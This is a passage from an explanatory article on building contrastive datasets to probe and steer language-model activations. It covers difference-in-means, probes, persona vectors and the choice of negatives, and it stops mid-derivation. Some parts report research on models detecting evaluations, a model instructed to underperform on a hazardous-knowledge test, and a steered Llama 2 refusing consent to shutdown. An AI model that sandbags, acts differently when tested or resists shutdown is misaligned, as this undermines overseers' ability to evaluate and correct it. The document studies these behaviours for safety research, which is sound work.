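# Generating contrastive data with language models to probe internal representations

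## Contrastive examples, and how a direction is read from them

Contrastive data generation is a method in interpretability, the field that studies what trained neural networks compute internally. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents some property of a text, such as a statement being false or a review being favourable. She collects texts with and without the property, runs the model on both sets, and compares the numbers it computes internally. She can then use a consistent difference between the sets to detect the property or to change what the model writes. Language models now write most of the texts for such comparisons.

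A contrastive pair consists of a text with the property (the positive) and a text without it (the negative), both from the same source text, question or topic. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to look for a sign that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, distinguishes tests from real use. In one pair, both texts contain a question about whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with the choices (A) Yes and (B) No. The texts differ only in the final answer, which is (A) in the positive and (B) in the negative.

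### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

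An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation. A twenty-token sentence therefore yields 520 activations, and the researcher has to decide which to compare.

Most methods use a single layer. Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction at each of their model's 80 layers and kept the one that classified best. Their four best directions came from layers 23 and 24. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer a little under halfway up in each of three models before they began. A later sweep over ten depths showed that other layers would have done little better.

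Choosing the token position takes more thought. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found the useful positions by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. Then they ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, substituted the saved activations one at a time, and recorded how far each substitution moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Besides the city name and the end of the prompt, the influential positions were the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because, at the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

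The activation at a punctuation mark also encodes which mark it is. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) subtracts the mean activation for each token, such as the full stop or the question mark, so that a probe cannot separate sentences by the mark they end with.

For longer texts, researchers often pool over tokens, reducing many positions to one number. Nguyen and colleagues score every token and average the scores. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering methods, uses the score of the highest-scoring token. A single word can then decide the result, which suits a concept like "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" better than one like truthfulness. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token alone separated the texts better than the maximum did in all three of their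 models.

### Two formulas for a direction

Let $h$ be the activation for one text, at the chosen layer and position. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results (the dot product $w\cdot h$), and converts the sum into a probability that the text is a positive:

$$p(\text{positive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Logistic regression, the usual way of training such a probe, finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$ over the training texts. The weight vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, which researchers take to represent the concept.

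Difference-in-means needs no training. It is the mean activation of the positives minus the mean activation of the negatives:

$$w=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}=\frac{1}{n^{+}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pos}}h_i\;-\;\frac{1}{n^{-}}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{neg}}h_j$$

A new text again gets the score $w\cdot h$. The literature also knows this direction as the mass-mean probe or DiffMean.

The two formulas usually give different directions, because logistic regression accounts for how widely each class scatters. If both classes scatter in the same bell-shaped way, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the direction that separates them best is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$, which tilts away from the line between the means. Marks and Tegmark regard this tilt as a defect. If a second feature is unrelated to truth in the data, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts to cancel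 the interference and no longer points along truth. The second feature averages out in the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues for the trained probe because it uses every activation instead of two averages, and can separate classes that the difference of means separates badly. The relative weight of these arguments depends on whether the researcher wants a good classifier or a direction that represents the feature accurately.

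### A worked example

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers. The concept is a favourable review. The first number rises with how favourable the text is and the second with its length. (Real activations do not come with such labels.) The researcher has two positives, $(3,4)$ and $(2,2)$, and two negatives, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The means are

$$\mu^{+}=(2.5,\,3),\qquad \mu^{-}=(0.5,\,1),\qquad w=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}=(2,\,2).$$

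A fifth text now arrives, a long and thoroughly hostile review with activation $(0,5)$.

| Text | Activation | Score $w\cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive A | (3, 4) | 14 |
| Positive B | (2, 2) | 8 |
| Negative C | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Negative D | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Fifth text, a negative | (0, 5) | 10 |

The point halfway between the two means, $(1.5, 2)$, scores 7 and is a natural cut-off. The hostile review scores 10, so the detector classifies it as favourable.

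The standard measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. It needs no cut-off, and random guessing gives 0.5. The first four texts form four positive-negative pairs, and the positive scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1.0. Adding the fifth text, the hostile review, makes six pairs. The positive scores higher in every pair except Positive B and the review, so the AUROC drops to 5/6, or about 0.83. Researchers compute AUROC on held-out texts because a score from the texts that produced the direction, like the 1.0 here, can be misleadingly high.

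Suppose the researcher now replaces the negatives with reviews that are equally hostile but match the positives in length, say $(1,4)$ and $(0,2)$. Their mean is $(0.5,3)$, so the direction becomes $(2,0)$. The fifth text scores 0, below both positives, which score 6 and 4. The model, the positives and the concept have not changed.

### The data define the direction

Nothing in the difference-in-means formula refers to favourable reviews. The labels sort texts into two piles, and the formula subtracts one average from the other. Suppose each activation is a sum of contributions, one for each property $k$ of the text, where $f_k$ is the amount of the property and $v_k$ the direction along which the model represents it. Then

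$$\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}=\sum_k\left(\bar f_k^{+}-\bar f_k^{-}\right)v_k .$$

Each property contributes to the direction in proportion to its average difference between the two sets, so a property with equal averages contributes nothing. In the example, the sets differed by 2 in favourableness and by 2 in length, so length contributed as much to the first direction as favourableness did. This account assumes that activations are sums of such contributions, and researchers have found features that do not fit that assumption. Even without it, subtraction keeps every average difference in the activations, whatever its cause.

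A confound is a property other than the target that differs systematically between the sets. Logistic regression does not exclude confounds, because it can use anything that predicts the label in the training texts, as length did perfectly in the first four reviews.

The effect shows up even in very clean data. Marks and Tegmark labelled statements of the form "x is larger than y" as true or false, and did the same for "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the two sets, so a "truth direction" from the first would rank the second backwards. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two sets shared a direction. Their statements about which country a city is in have a related problem, because truth correlates with the probability of the text at 0.85. The correlation is −0.63 for the negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in…".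 Probes trained on statements and negations together did better on other datasets than probes trained on the plain statements alone, mostly because they were more accurate on other negated sentences.

### Detecting and steering

A researcher can use a direction to detect a concept, by computing $w\cdot h$ on new texts, or to steer the model, by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it generates:

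$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+\alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector. Detection requires only that positives score higher than negatives, whereas steering requires the later layers to respond to the added vector in the intended way.

The best direction for one job is often not the best for the other. Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts and found almost no difference in detection, with a mean AUROC of 0.942 for difference-in-means and 0.940 for linear probes. Then they steered with the same directions and had a judge, a language model that scores texts, rate the output from 0 to 2. Difference-in-means averaged 0.239 and the probes 0.098. (Simply prompting the model averaged 0.894.)

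Sadeghi and Becker, who studied truthfulness and sentiment, also found a gap in detection, with the best probe directions scoring 0.96 to 0.98 and difference-in-means 0.60 to 0.89. On truthfulness, those probe directions steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as difference-in-means at an equal side effect on unrelated text, but on sentiment they steered about as well. The two papers disagree about how much worse difference-in-means is at detection, possibly because they tested different concepts. Many of the concepts in *AxBench* are close to single words, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 there.

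Detection and steering make different demands on a direction, so a fault in the data can ruin it for one use but not the other. Galeone and colleagues gave Gemma 2-2B fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and fifty matched questions about real ones. A probe on the activations separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 on. Steering with the difference-in-means direction should have made the model decline more questions about invented places, but it declined fewer and fabricated more. The tokens that the direction promotes had no clear pattern, and the researchers concluded that it had captured differences in the structure of the prompts. This is weak evidence for the cause, and it comes from one small model. A direction based on prompt structure would still work for detection, as long as the detector was used only on prompts of the same kind.

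Marks and Tegmark obtained the reverse with a dataset unrelated to truth, made up of nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on it did worse than chance at detecting truth where true statements tend to be improbable. But adding the difference-in-means direction from this dataset to LLaMA-2-13B's activations moved the model's truth rating of false statements about Spanish vocabulary 70% of the way to its rating of true ones. This probably worked because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the vocabulary statements.

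Steering can also fail when the data are sound. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a study of 24 controlled binary concepts, attributes some failures to concepts that are present in the activations but whose separating direction does not line up with the model's output projection, the final step that turns activations into next-token predictions. Either this misalignment or flawed data could explain a result from Nguyen and colleagues. Their chosen direction detected test prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, but when they instructed the model to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, steering with their probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

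### Contrasts before language models wrote them

Researchers were changing one thing in a text and holding the rest fixed before they used the method to study activations. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. They wanted to improve classifiers, and found that the accuracy of a neural network trained on the original reviews fell from 79.3% on original reviews to 55.7% on edited ones. Workers took about five minutes to edit each review and earned $0.65 for it. The whole study, including a second dataset of sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

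In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited examples from ten test sets just enough to change the correct label. In one picture caption, for instance, they changed "two" dogs to "three". They preferred experts to crowd workers for this task, and estimated that 1,000 examples would take about one person-week. They advised against automating the edits, arguing that a program that could edit a text to change its correct label would in most cases already have to be able to do the task being tested.

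Templates were the alternative that took less work. *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark by Warstadt and colleagues, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is minimally different and ungrammatical, along the lines of "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Linguists wrote the grammar templates, a program filled them in, and crowd workers checked the labels. Such pairs give tight control over length and word frequency, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the sentences for their lack of structural variety and implausible meanings. Li and Kim still used them in 2026 to compute difference-in-means directions for grammaticality in 25 models. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and numbers are also made from templates, with a slot for each name in a fixed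 sentence and a fact that determines the label.

To write a template, someone must know in advance which words carry the concept. This works for subject-verb agreement and for capitals, but hardly at all for flattery or veiled threats. With a language model, a researcher can instead describe nearly any concept in a sentence and ask for texts that express it. Wu and colleagues released datasets for all 16,000 concepts in an existing catalogue. Their generator, the language model that writes the examples, was GPT-4o mini, which cost less than $0.00006 per example. Kaushik and colleagues paid more than ten thousand times as much for one edit, although each edit was a careful human revision that the researchers then inspected by hand.

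The researcher can also ask a generator for more control than a crowd worker would tolerate, such as removing only the concept while keeping the topic, length and tone the same. The generator may not fully comply. A template holds every word outside its slots constant, but a generator writes each text from scratch, so the positives and negatives may differ in ways the researcher didn't request.

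## How language models write the two sides of a contrast

*AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds directions for steering a model from one word to another, lists length, syntax, vocabulary overlap, answer format and task framing among the usual unwanted differences between positives and negatives. Researchers use four main methods to limit these differences, ranging from free responses that share only a question to texts that are identical up to the final token.

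### Opposed system prompts

A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes a conversation. To build a contrast for boastfulness, a researcher could instruct the model in one system prompt to praise its own abilities at every chance, and in another to be modest about them. She then asks the model, under each prompt, how to start a vegetable garden. The boastful response might begin "You have found the best gardener alive. Plant tomatoes," and the modest one "I can suggest a few things. Tomatoes are a good start."

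Chen and colleagues automated this idea in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. A strong language model writes the opposed system prompts, the model under study answers a set of questions under each, and a judge scores the responses. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed this protocol in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction to produce 100 generations per persona. GPT-4.1-mini scored each generation from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the persona and, separately, on coherence. The researchers kept only generations that passed a threshold on both scores, averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, and took the difference in means. They found high agreement between the judge and human raters. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used the same numbers of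 questions and phrasings and set both thresholds at 50.

The two sides share their questions, but the responses can differ in any way. A boastful response may be longer, contain more superlatives and give less gardening advice, and all of these differences affect the direction. The direction also depends on the negative instruction. Wu and Henriksson's negative prompts ask for the opposite trait, such as pessimism for optimism, so an ordinary response lies somewhere between the two sides. One of their directions contrasts made-up answers with factual ones. Steering Qwen3-4B, a small open model, towards "factual" made its answers to school questions worse, with one of the largest drops they saw. This is only weak evidence against the data, because steering this model towards any of the seven opposite traits lowered the quality of its answers.

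The generator may ignore the instruction and just answer the question about gardening. Filtering by the judge's trait score should remove most of these responses. But a response that names the trait outright ("As a boastful assistant, I…") gets a high score and stays in the dataset, so the direction partly reflects the word "boastful".

Refusals can make the two sides differ in topic as well as in the trait, a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose the trait is cruelty, and the model writes cruel answers to only 8 of the 20 questions, the milder ones. The filter removes the refusals from the positives, but the negatives still include kind answers to all 20 questions. The researcher can prevent this by dropping both responses to a question whenever either fails the filter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which applied the pipeline to 240 traits, compared scores within pairs and kept a trait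 only if at least ten pairs had scores 50 or more points apart.

A model whose text seldom passes the filter can still produce a useful direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the pipeline on versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during its training. The earliest versions wrote incoherent text or failed to express the persona, so the pipeline produced no direction. Among later versions, some that seldom passed the filter gave directions that steered as strongly as those from versions that passed often. Filtering depends on a judge that scores the right thing, and the judge's instructions can change the scores a great deal. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 score the same responses under two sets of instructions for signs that a model recognized a test. Across the Olmo versions trained further after pretraining, GPT-5.4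 found such signs in 57 to 67% of responses under one set and in 3 to 6% under the other.

### One question, two fixed answers

Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, uses pairs of nearly identical texts. For the concept of flattery, both texts might contain the question "A friend shows you her dull poem. What do you tell her? (A) It is wonderful. (B) It lost me halfway." The positive text ends with "(A)" and the negative with "(B)". The researcher inserts the letter as the model's answer instead of having the model write one, records the activation at the letter, and averages the differences between the paired activations over hundreds of questions.

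The letter can stand for the concept only if the model connects it with the option it labels. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 continue after the inserted letter. It typically justified the answer, even when this meant agreeing with a user it would normally contradict.

The letter is also a difference in its own right, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the contributions of the two letters to the activation, and let (A) be the positive answer in a fraction $p$ of the questions. The letters then add the following to the difference in means:

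$$\left[p\,v_A+(1-p)\,v_B\right]-\left[(1-p)\,v_A+p\,v_B\right]=(2p-1)(v_A-v_B)$$

This is zero at $p=0.5$ but $0.4\,(v_A-v_B)$ at $p=0.7$. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the letters evenly in all their training sets. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) presents each question with its options in both orders and averages the results.

Balancing the answer letters does not guarantee that the activations contain anything else of interest. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations along the two axes of greatest variation and checked whether they separated by behaviour as well as by letter. This separation appeared about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the smaller chat model it emerged suddenly at layer 10. The exact token position at which the activation is read also matters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model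 Scale* (2026) reused Nguyen and colleagues' questions on other models, where a fixed position often landed on an end marker or on padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length. It instead read the activation at the parenthesis that closes the answer.

Many of the questions in this line of work come from a collection that Perez and colleagues released in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each question comes with one answer that matches a behaviour and one that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* takes its training questions from this collection. People wrote part of the collection, despite the words "Model-Written" in Perez and colleagues' title, and Panickssery and colleagues used that part for four of their seven behaviours, including a preference for immediate rewards. GPT-4 wrote their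 questions on refusal and hallucination (inventing facts). Their sets contained between 290 and 1,000 questions, and computing a direction took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

The two options can still differ in more than the concept. One of the hallucination questions asks whether the Marauder's Map, an object from the Harry Potter books, played a role in America's entry into the First World War. The invented answer agrees that it did, while the accurate one rejects the idea. A direction computed from many such questions could reflect agreement with the user as much as invention. The set also includes valid questions with a fabricated answer, which should weaken the link between agreement and invention.

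Nguyen and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. Their chosen direction, which reached an AUROC of 0.816, came from 203 questions about being under evaluation that they wrote with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another direction, from 612 questions about whether a factual statement is true, reached 0.795, even though those questions have nothing to do with being under evaluation. Both directions may partly capture the difference between a correct answer and an incorrect one. The comparison is rough because they chose the layer for each direction using the same kind of test question. Prompt length alone scored only 0.584, so it does not explain the result.

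A dataset's name can mislead readers about which answer counts as the positive, so this is also worth checking. When Panickssery and colleagues added their "survival instinct" direction, Llama 2 told the user to feel free to unplug it, and when they subtracted the direction, it refused to consent.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether directions from answer letters work on ordinary prose. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that they do, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes the transfer they reported as limited. The scores are consistent with both views. GPT-4 rated free responses from the smaller chat model on a ten-point scale. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the score for short-sighted choices from 0.20 to 4.38, but raised the score for refusal only from 4.60 to 4.62.

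### Rewriting a text

Many concepts do not fit into a choice between two options. For these, the researcher can give the generator a finished text and ask it to change only the concept. Suppose the source is "The committee met on Tuesday and, to nobody's surprise, botched the vote," and the generator is asked to remove the contempt but keep the facts, length and structure. It might return "The committee met on Tuesday and, after a short debate, postponed the vote." This removes the contempt, but it also removes the fact that the committee made a mistake. A better rewrite would be "The committee met on Tuesday and, as in earlier sessions, miscounted the vote."

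This recipe holds topic, facts and length constant only as far as the generator follows its instructions. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) aims for this control with 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five, the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. One sentence in each pair shows a high level of the trait and the other a low level, and the two match in length, topic and syntax. The paper steers towards a low level by reversing the direction for the high level.

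A rewrite that reverses a concept gives a different direction from one that removes it. Removing the contempt from the sentence about the committee leaves a neutral report, while reversing it produces praise. The difference between the original and the reversed text therefore contains admiration as well as contempt. The researcher has to decide which contrast she wants before writing the instruction.

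Rewriting can also make authorship differ between the two sets. If people wrote the positives and a generator rewrote each one into a negative, only the negatives have the generator's style, and a probe could separate the sets perfectly by telling human text from machine text. Possible remedies are to have the generator paraphrase the positives too, or to edit in both directions, as Kaushik and colleagues had workers do with film reviews. The formula for answer letters applies here, with $p$ as the share of positives that are rewrites and $1-p$ as the share of negatives that are. If half of the source texts have the concept and half lack it, the effect of authorship cancels on average.

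A cautious generator may leave some of the concept in place, for instance by replacing "botched" with "bungled". It may also refuse to add a threat or a slur, or add one but follow it with a disclaimer. Gardner and colleagues objected to automated editing because a program able to make the edits could probably do the task already. This objection matters less here because they were building tests of ability, whereas a researcher studying one model's activations benefits from a generator that handles the concept well.

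### One task in two framings

A researcher can also keep the task the same and change only the words that introduce it. For example, "what is the capital of Peru?" can follow either "This question comes from an exam:" or "This question comes from a traveller:". Heidari and colleagues used 16 such pairs from Hua and colleagues (2025) to find a direction for evaluation awareness. In each pair, the model is told in one prompt that it is talking to an AI evaluator and in the other that it is talking to a real user. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. In a chat format, this token is normally the same in both prompts, so the framing can affect the activation only through the earlier text.

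With such short prompts, the researcher can write and check every pair by hand, and the model under study cannot refuse or ignore an instruction. But the framing deliberately names the concept, so the direction could represent words such as "evaluator" more than the situation they describe.

Heidari and colleagues tested this on prompts without the framing, using real user conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The two groups also differ in topic, style and length. The researchers argue that the direction is unlikely to depend on these differences, because the 16 pairs hold them constant. The argument is reasonable for topic, but mentioning an evaluator may also suggest a formal style, and matching the rest of the prompt would not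 remove that association.

One of their results gives some support to this worry. When they averaged scores over all tokens in the middle layers of the largest model, the direction ranked the groups backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The cut-off they had set with two other benchmarks was also oriented the wrong way. Which group scored higher therefore depended on the benchmark, which should not happen if the direction represented evaluation alone.

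### Which model writes the text

Several models can help make one dataset. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to adapt the prompts, OLMo-3 to write the responses and GPT-4.1-mini to judge them. Which model writes the instructions seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) used different models to write opposed system prompts for LLaMA-3-8B and found that larger models improved the steering results only incrementally.

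It is less clear how much the author of the recorded text matters. A model computes an activation from the tokens up to that point, so identical tokens in an identical context give the same activation whether the model sampled them or the researcher pasted them in. The source of the text matters because it determines which texts enter the average:

$$\mu^{+}=\sum_x q^{+}(x)\,h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation on text $x$ in its context, and $q^{+}(x)$ is the probability that the source writes $x$ as a positive. If the probed model is the source, the average is over texts that the model tends to write. This suits a detector for the model's own behaviour, but the model must be able to produce the concept and not refuse to. Another model can supply texts for concepts that the probed model refuses to express, and the researcher can run the same texts through many models. The average is then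 over texts that reflect the other model's style and habits.

Token-forced text, which the researcher places in the context as the model's own answer, can have any content, including content the model would almost never write. Marks and Tegmark's work with likely and unlikely words suggests that activations reflect how probable a text is. If a researcher inserts rude and polite answers into the context of a model trained to be polite, the rude answers are less probable, so the difference in mean activations reflects improbability as well as rudeness.

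Sampling responses under opposed system prompts makes a rude answer probable, because one of the prompts tells the model to be rude. But the instruction is then part of the context and affects every activation in the response. Rerunning the same responses without the system prompts removes the instruction but makes the rude answer improbable again. Neither version isolates rudeness, so it is useful to compute a direction from each and check how similar the two are.

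A model may also treat inserted text as someone else's. In one of Panickssery and colleagues' examples, a Sikh user asks which of two statements about religion the assistant agrees with. After an inserted "(B)", Llama 2 called this "the choice you have made", as though the user had picked the answer. Nguyen and colleagues applied their direction to conversations in which another model had scripted deceptive and honest behaviour. The deceptive conversations tended to look more like tests. This might be because of the deception or because the scripts sound artificial, and Nguyen and colleagues call for more investigation before drawing conclusions. A researcher would have to build the same contrast from both sampled and forced text in one model to settle the question.

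### Getting variety out of a generator

A language model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself. If asked for a story about a dishonest shopkeeper, it may return the same few names, settings and endings in different words. Researchers can get more variety by drawing a topic from a long list for each request, starting from a collection of real user instructions, or asking for different genres, such as a letter, a news report or a dialogue. Both sides of the contrast need the same topics and genres in the same proportions, or they will also differ in topic or genre.

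A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the researcher measures some property of each text, such as its formality. The value for response $j$ to request $i$ is $\mu+b_i+e_{ij}$, where $b_i$ is a shift that all responses to that request share and $e_{ij}$ is variation between individual responses. With variances $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average of $n$ responses to one request has variance

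$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

More samples reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. For $k$ requests with $m$ responses each, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Suppose that only 5% of the variation comes from the request, so $\rho=0.05$. Then 1,000 responses to one request are equivalent to about 20 independent examples. Dividing the 1,000 responses evenly among 20 requests raises that to about 290, and among 100 requests to about 690. The value of $\rho$ is invented, but a single request can never yield the equivalent of more than $1/\rho$ independent examples, however many responses the researcher collects.

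In the persona vectors pipeline, both sides answer the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction. The wordings of the system prompts do not cancel, because each side has its own. With five wordings, a peculiarity of one affects about a fifth of the responses on its side. For example, one of Wu and Henriksson's instructions for "evil" mentions harming people and causing suffering, which is narrower than evil in general. Adding wordings would correct this, but adding questions would not. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used 50 system prompts per trait, half for the trait and half for its opposite, to rescale the scores it computed from trait directions. Each prompt was one to five sentences long.

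One advantage of contrastive activation addition is that it uses many varied pairs of prompts, whereas an earlier method, activation addition, used a single pair. Panickssery and colleagues describe the earlier method as inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the choice of prompt, and they credit hundreds of diverse pairs with reducing the noise.

Repetition can also inflate the test score, because a probe can do well by recognizing a request whose responses appear in both the training and test sets. It is safer to keep related examples in the same set. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, for instance, splits its questions by shared context, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering on 20 prompts not used to build the directions.

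### What each recipe controls

| Recipe | Topic | Length | Wording | Who writes the recorded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed system prompts | Same questions, unless the filter removes different ones from each side | Free | Free | The probed model |
| One question, two fixed answers | Same | Same | Same except for the answer letter | A person or a generator; the researcher inserts the letter |
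| Rewriting | Same if the generator complies | Close if the generator complies | Similar, with changes beyond the concept likely | A generator, sometimes with a person as author of one side |
| One task, two framings | Same task | Nearly the same | Same except for the framing, which often names the concept | Usually the researcher |

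## Random, neutral and hard negatives

A researcher using any of these methods has to decide what the negatives contain in place of the concept. Suppose the concept is anger and the positives are angry letters about late deliveries. The negatives could be affectionate letters, which express an opposite feeling, or bus timetables, which express none. They could also be letters of grief, which are as emotional as the positives but not angry. The letters of grief are hard negatives, meaning texts that resemble the positives in topic or wording but lack the concept.

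### One set of positives, three directions

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first rises with anger, the second with the strength of any emotion, and the third with friendliness. The angry letters average $(2,2,0)$. The last three columns below give the scores of three new texts: an angry letter $(2,2,0)$, a letter of grief $(0,2,0)$ and a curt, unfriendly note $(0,0,-2)$.

| Negatives | Their mean | Direction $\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$ | Angry letter | Letter of grief | Curt note |
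|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate letters (the opposite) | (0, 2, 2) | (2, 0, −2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bus timetables (absence) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Letters of grief (a near neighbour) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With affectionate letters as negatives, the curt note scores as high as the angry letter. With timetables as negatives, the letter of grief scores 4, which is the cut-off halfway between the two means. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, although both use the same positives.

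Letters of grief work best as negatives in this example partly because it has no number for sadness. Suppose a fourth number rises with sadness and the letters of grief average 2 on it. The direction becomes $(2,0,0,-2)$, and an angry letter that is also sad, $(2,2,0,2)$, scores 0. Mixing several neighbouring emotions into the negatives reduces the problem. If grief makes up a quarter of the negatives and the rest express fear, envy and excitement, the weight on sadness becomes −0.5 and the same letter scores 3.

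A random negative is a text chosen without regard to the positives, so it usually differs from them in subject and format as well as in the concept being probed. If the positive is an angry letter about a late delivery, a random negative might be a timetable. Random negatives are popular because one set can be used for any number of concepts. A neutral negative keeps the subject and format of the positive but leaves out the concept, as in an unemotional letter about the same delivery.

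### Random negatives for 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues trained every detector in *AxBench* on random negatives. Their 500 concepts were short descriptions, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment", that OpenAI models had already written for directions in sparse autoencoders. These networks learn, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few of many thousand directions.

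Each concept has 72 positives and 72 negatives for training. GPT-4o mini first assigned the concept to a genre: text, code or maths. The researchers then drew instructions of that genre from existing collections, and GPT-4o mini answered each one, working the concept into its answer. They prompted it to include the concept even if the answer became less coherent, and discouraged it from copying words from the concept's description. For the negatives, the Gemma model under study answered instructions with no mention of any concept. All 500 concepts share these negatives, which saved money.

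The test texts are separate and include a few hard negatives as well as random ones. The table gives the mean AUROC over all concepts for two layers in each of two Gemma models.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| A language model rates whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using the direction that best separates the training texts | 0.917 |
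| Bag-of-words | 0.914 |
| Main axis of the differences between randomly paired texts | 0.712 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using the direction that the concept describes | 0.695 |

The pairwise method probably does badly because it pairs texts without regard to their labels. The two results for sparse autoencoders differ only in how the researchers chose the direction, so the gap between them suggests that many descriptions fit their directions poorly. Wu and colleagues accept that this mismatch explains at least part of the low score.

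### Word counts and authorship

Bag-of-words, a logistic regression on word counts, never uses the activations, yet it scores within 0.028 of the best method. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models, though it may also help that many of the concepts are word-like. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found information in the activations that isn't already on the surface of the text.

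The design may introduce one such bias, although Wu and colleagues did not measure its effect. In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote every positive and Gemma wrote every negative, so a probe could reach perfect training accuracy by recognizing which model wrote each text. The positives are also the only texts with a concept forced into them, which sometimes makes them less coherent. Gemma also probably assigns higher probability to its own answers than to GPT-4o mini's. Each of these differences contributes to the difference in means.

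However, the language model that rated the texts was asked only whether the concept was present, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.929. This is some evidence that the concept itself separates the texts, so a detector could score well without using authorship. Whether a given probe uses the concept or authorship cannot be determined from its AUROC.

The same doubt applies to later work on the benchmark. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) divided the smaller Gemma model's activations into 5,796 regions without labels, and for each concept kept the region that best separated the 144 training texts. The selected regions scored 0.937 at a layer where difference-in-means scored 0.946, and she presents this as evidence that the regions are meaningful. But bag-of-words scored 0.931 on the same test, and a search over thousands of regions could pick one that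 responds to GPT-4o mini's style.

The shared negatives make a partial remedy possible. Let $\mu_c^{+}$ be the mean activation of the positives for concept $c$, $\bar\mu^{+}$ the average of these means over all concepts, and $\mu^{-}$ the mean of the shared negatives. If the researcher subtracts the average direction $\bar w$ from the direction for one concept, the negatives drop out:

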